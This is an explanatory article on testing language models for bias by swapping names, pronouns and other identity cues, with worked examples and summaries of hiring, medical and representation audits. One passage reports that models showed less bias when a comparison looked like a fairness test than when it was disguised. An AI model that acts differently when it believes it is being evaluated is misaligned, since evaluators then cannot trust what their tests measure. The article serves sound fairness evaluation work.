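2. Make copies that differ in a single cue, such as a name, a pronoun, a dialect or a stated identity.
3. Run every copy, ideally several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently.
4. Compare the answers across many prompts, with several names or phrasings for each group.

Suppose an employer wants to use a chatbot to screen applicants for accounting jobs. The evaluator writes a CV with a degree and five years' experience, and makes two copies, one for "Emily" and one for "Lakisha". She submits both for 1,000 vacancies, with these invented results:

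| | Lakisha invited | Lakisha rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Emily invited | 540 | 40 |
| Emily rejected | 20 | 400 |

The model invites Emily 580 times and Lakisha 560 times, a gap of 2 percentage points. Only the 60 vacancies where the decisions differ provide evidence about the gap. If the names made no difference, those 60 should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen by chance a little over 1% of the time.

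The evaluator should also submit Emily's CV twice, unchanged. If the decision still differs for 60 vacancies, the number of differing decisions is not by itself evidence of bias, and only the lopsided split suggests it. Such instability is common. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of identical repeats.

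Because the CVs are otherwise identical, the change of name must have caused the gap. An evaluation of real applicants can seldom establish a cause so clearly. But the test doesn't measure how the program treats real Black women. Their CVs differ from other applicants' in ways that the evaluator held constant, and many of these women have names that suggest nothing about race. The gap among real applicants could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

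### OpenAI's test of users' names

Eloundou and colleagues applied the method to ordinary conversations, using 1.1 million requests from paying ChatGPT users. They changed only the name the system had on record for the user and generated new answers. The study covered six OpenAI models, two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white).

With no yes-or-no decision to count, they had another model, GPT-4o, compare pairs of answers and judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. GPT-4o did not know which answer belonged to whom. The researchers then subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, to remove differences that arise by chance. For example, a request for "ECE" projects could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If everyone has a 50% chance of each answer, 25% of pairs will give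 education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another 25% will do the opposite, so the net rate is zero. If women get education 60% of the time and men 40%, the net rate is

(0.6 × 0.6) − (0.4 × 0.4) = 20%.

In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. But when users asked for a story, the rate for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The accuracy, clarity and other qualities of the answers did not differ significantly by gender or race.

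The gender results are more trustworthy than the racial ones. On a sample of answer pairs, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white users. The test covered only English prompts and used mostly American name data. Because it replayed each request word for word, it could not detect whether some people get worse answers because of how they write. Eloundou and colleagues cite other work that found GPT-4 less accurate for users with limited English.

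### Audits of newer models

Employers do use language models to judge other people, and several recent audits test this directly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real American job adverts. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. A further test compared men's and women's names. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points:

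| Model | White rate minus Black rate | Men's rate minus women's rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by slightly more than the 1.6-point gap found in a large field experiment on American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points for a small Llama model. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but they tested only one older model.

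Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care, none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the shortlisting gap between Black-sounding and white-sounding names was 0.2 points, and the data ruled out anything much above half a point. A candidate's place in the list had a measured effect at least as large as that of any demographic cue.

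Their study also shows how easily a test can go wrong. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of applications, applications with Black-sounding names scored 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale because those names had been attached to weaker applications in that subset. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain. They varied the patient's race and sex, sometimes stating them and sometimes implying them only through a name. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and every comparison of pain ratings ruled out a difference of one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage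 points. The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. Depending on the model, the same white male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

These audits are good evidence that a name alone now has little effect in simple tests, but the effect can be larger in a more realistic setting. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) started with models that showed almost no bias when screening CVs under instructions not to discriminate. Adding an employer's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates raised gaps in interview rates to as much as 12 percentage points. The gaps favoured Black and female candidates, so an evaluator who tested only for harm to those groups would have missed them.

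### Eleven sets of pronouns

Most of these tests use two genders. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) use 11 sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and eight sets of neopronouns (newer pronouns), such as "xe" and "ze". They tested 22 models and averaged seven measures into one score. The measures include whether a model keeps using a person's pronouns, whether its tone changes depending on the pronouns, and whether it solves the same maths problem equally well when the problem is about "xem" instead of "him".

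Claude 4 was the best at continuing with the given pronouns, doing so 75% of the time on average, and Zephyr was the worst, at 19%. Maths scores hardly changed with the pronoun. When a prompt mentioned only a friend's job or hobbies, no model ever produced a neopronoun. When the prompt mentioned a job, Claude 4 used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. Nearly all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

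The separate measures are more informative than the index. The pronoun score, for instance, rewards consistency:

score = 1 / (1 + standard deviation of accuracy / mean accuracy).

A model that is right 20% of the time for every set of pronouns scores a perfect 1. One that is right 95% of the time for "he", "she" and "they" and 60% of the time for the other eight scores about 0.82, even though it is more accurate for every set. Pronouns are also an imperfect cue for gender, since some nonbinary people use "she" or "he", and a transgender woman may use the same pronouns as any other woman.

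Another difficulty is that the measure for jobs leaves out "they" and treats an equal share for each remaining set of pronouns as ideal. A model with a perfect score would therefore use neopronouns for eight out of ten of the friends it didn't refer to as "they". Hardly anyone would want that, but the right share is hard to determine.

### Who should appear

When a user asks for a picture of a doctor, an image generator has to give the doctor some appearance. A text generator can leave more unspecified, but it often supplies a name or pronoun. No single invented doctor is a mistake, so an evaluator can only look at many of them and compare the mix with some population. The finding depends on which population she chooses.

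Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked each of six current models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. The researchers list three possible benchmarks: women's share of actual chief executives (33.0%), their share of the population (49.8%), and an equal share for each category (50%). Every model exceeded all three, but the lowest result, 77%, is 44 points too high by the first benchmark and 27 by the last.

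The choice matters more for other characteristics. Suppose 2% of a country's people are Hindu and its census lists five religions. If 3% of a model's characters are Hindu, the model is close to the population share but far below the 20% that equal shares would require. Equal shares also depend on how the census divides people. If it split Christians into Catholics and Protestants, their combined share would rise from 20% to 33%.

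Zheng and colleagues measured the effect on 51,840 characters generated by the six models, covering 12 places and six roles. Most of the analysis used prompts that told the model to specify each character's race, religion and sexual orientation but left the choice to the model. The researchers compared the same characters' mix of identities with each place's population and then with an equal split across categories, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for no overlap. Depending on the model, the average distance was 0.51 to 0.61 from the population and 0.46 to 0.56 from the equal split. When they classified results as within or outside a tolerance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, switching the comparison changed the classification of between 12.8% and 40.0% of results.

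The researchers ask evaluators to justify four choices: what they are assessing and for what use, whose representation counts, how to divide the shares, and which data to use. They prefer to base the shares on the resident population when a character is otherwise unspecified, because using the existing workforce would make the results of past discrimination the standard. They make an exception when the user wants to depict that workforce, as in a simulation of the labour market.

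Matching the population is a reasonable default, but a group that makes up 1% of the population would then rarely appear. An evaluator could set a minimum share for small groups, but would then have to defend the minimum and decide whose share to reduce. Comparing shares also doesn't measure how the model portrays people. For example, half of the chief executives in its outputs could be women, and the model could describe every one of them by her clothes.

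### What a name can stand for

A name can suggest class or age as well as race. "Lakisha" may suggest a social class, and "Doris" an age, so a difference in results between two names could reflect class or age instead of race. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 pairs of first names and surnames, which reduces the influence of any one name, but they acknowledge that they could not separate race from class. Adding more names doesn't solve the problem if Black-sounding names in general suggest a poorer background.

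The cue can also be too weak. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated identities in 14.8 million requests for advice. When asked to infer the user's race from distinctively Black names, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" in only 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names. A test that finds no gap may therefore mean that the model rarely inferred the identity from the cue.

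The direction of the racial gap also varied by cue. For each combination of model and type of advice (three of each), Tonneau and colleagues identified the direction found with most cues. Individual cues produced a gap in the opposite direction 32.4% of the time. The majority result isn't necessarily right, but an evaluator who used only one cue could easily have reported the opposite. Stating an identity explicitly doesn't necessarily reduce bias either. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports more bias when a prompt called someone a dialect speaker than when it used the dialect itself.

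That study is one of the few here from outside the United States. Another, *Beyond the Name* (2026), tests CVs for professional jobs in Australia across five ethnocultural backgrounds, and finds that a CV can reveal the applicant's background even without a name. The method can be used in other countries too. An evaluator in India, for example, could swap surnames that suggest caste, though someone would have to know which surnames do.

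A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models distribute charitable aid. When the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally. When the comparison was disguised, the bias was several times greater, though still small. The models also favoured minorities when they rated people one at a time, but penalised some groups when they ranked people side by side.

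Vohra and Ravikiran offer a less suspicious explanation for the equal treatment. The models in their study also gave tied ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the models may simply tie applications that are otherwise identical. But the models described the hobby comparisons as fairness tests just as often, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, an evaluator learns more by hiding the comparison among applications of varying quality.

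The most serious objection for a company choosing a model is that a general test may not predict how the model will behave in its product. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared seven models on common tests of gender and occupation, and on more realistic tasks such as writing bedtime stories. The model that looked least biased on the common tests was the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. Seven models is a small sample, but the rise in bias that Karvonen and Marks found after adding an employer's details supports the same conclusion.

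Despite these weaknesses, the method avoids some of the hardest problems in testing on real people. The evaluator doesn't need to ask for anyone's race or gender, store it or estimate it from surnames. She can also write as many test cases about older disabled women as she needs, whereas a real dataset might contain very few. But adding copies makes the result more precise only for the cases she has written. Vohra and Ravikiran's thousands of hiring requests, for example, all came from 12 basic CVs.

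A name test is therefore good for detecting whether a model reacts to names, but passing one is weak evidence that a product is fair. It works best as an early check, alongside tests with other cues and, where possible, results for real people.

### What the deploying company still has to find out

A developer can test a model's general behaviour, but only the company that builds a product with it can know who will depend on that product. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the duties of providers of general-purpose systems from those of the organisations that deploy them.

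Suppose a housing association uses a chatbot to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency. Once it has settled on this use, the association can list the direct stakeholders much as the fraud team did: tenants who report faults, other people who live with them, and the staff who act on the rankings. It must then work out who might get worse service. A name test by the developer would not reveal worse service for a tenant who describes a gas leak in poor English, or for one who uses a wheelchair and reports a broken lift without mentioning the chair.

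The association could adapt the method to its own concerns by taking a hundred past requests, rewriting each in the style of someone with limited English while keeping the fault the same, and comparing the rankings. It should use the same instructions and settings as the real product. It also has to decide what counts as a failure, since ranking a dripping tap too low matters less than missing a gas leak. Afterwards, it can check how long real tenants waited, which can't be measured with invented requests.

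The association will also have to repeat the test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes an audit run three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in all. A model with the same name showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later, and providers gave between zero and six months' notice before they changed or retired a model. The association should therefore record which version produced each ranking and keep its hundred requests so that it can test the next version.
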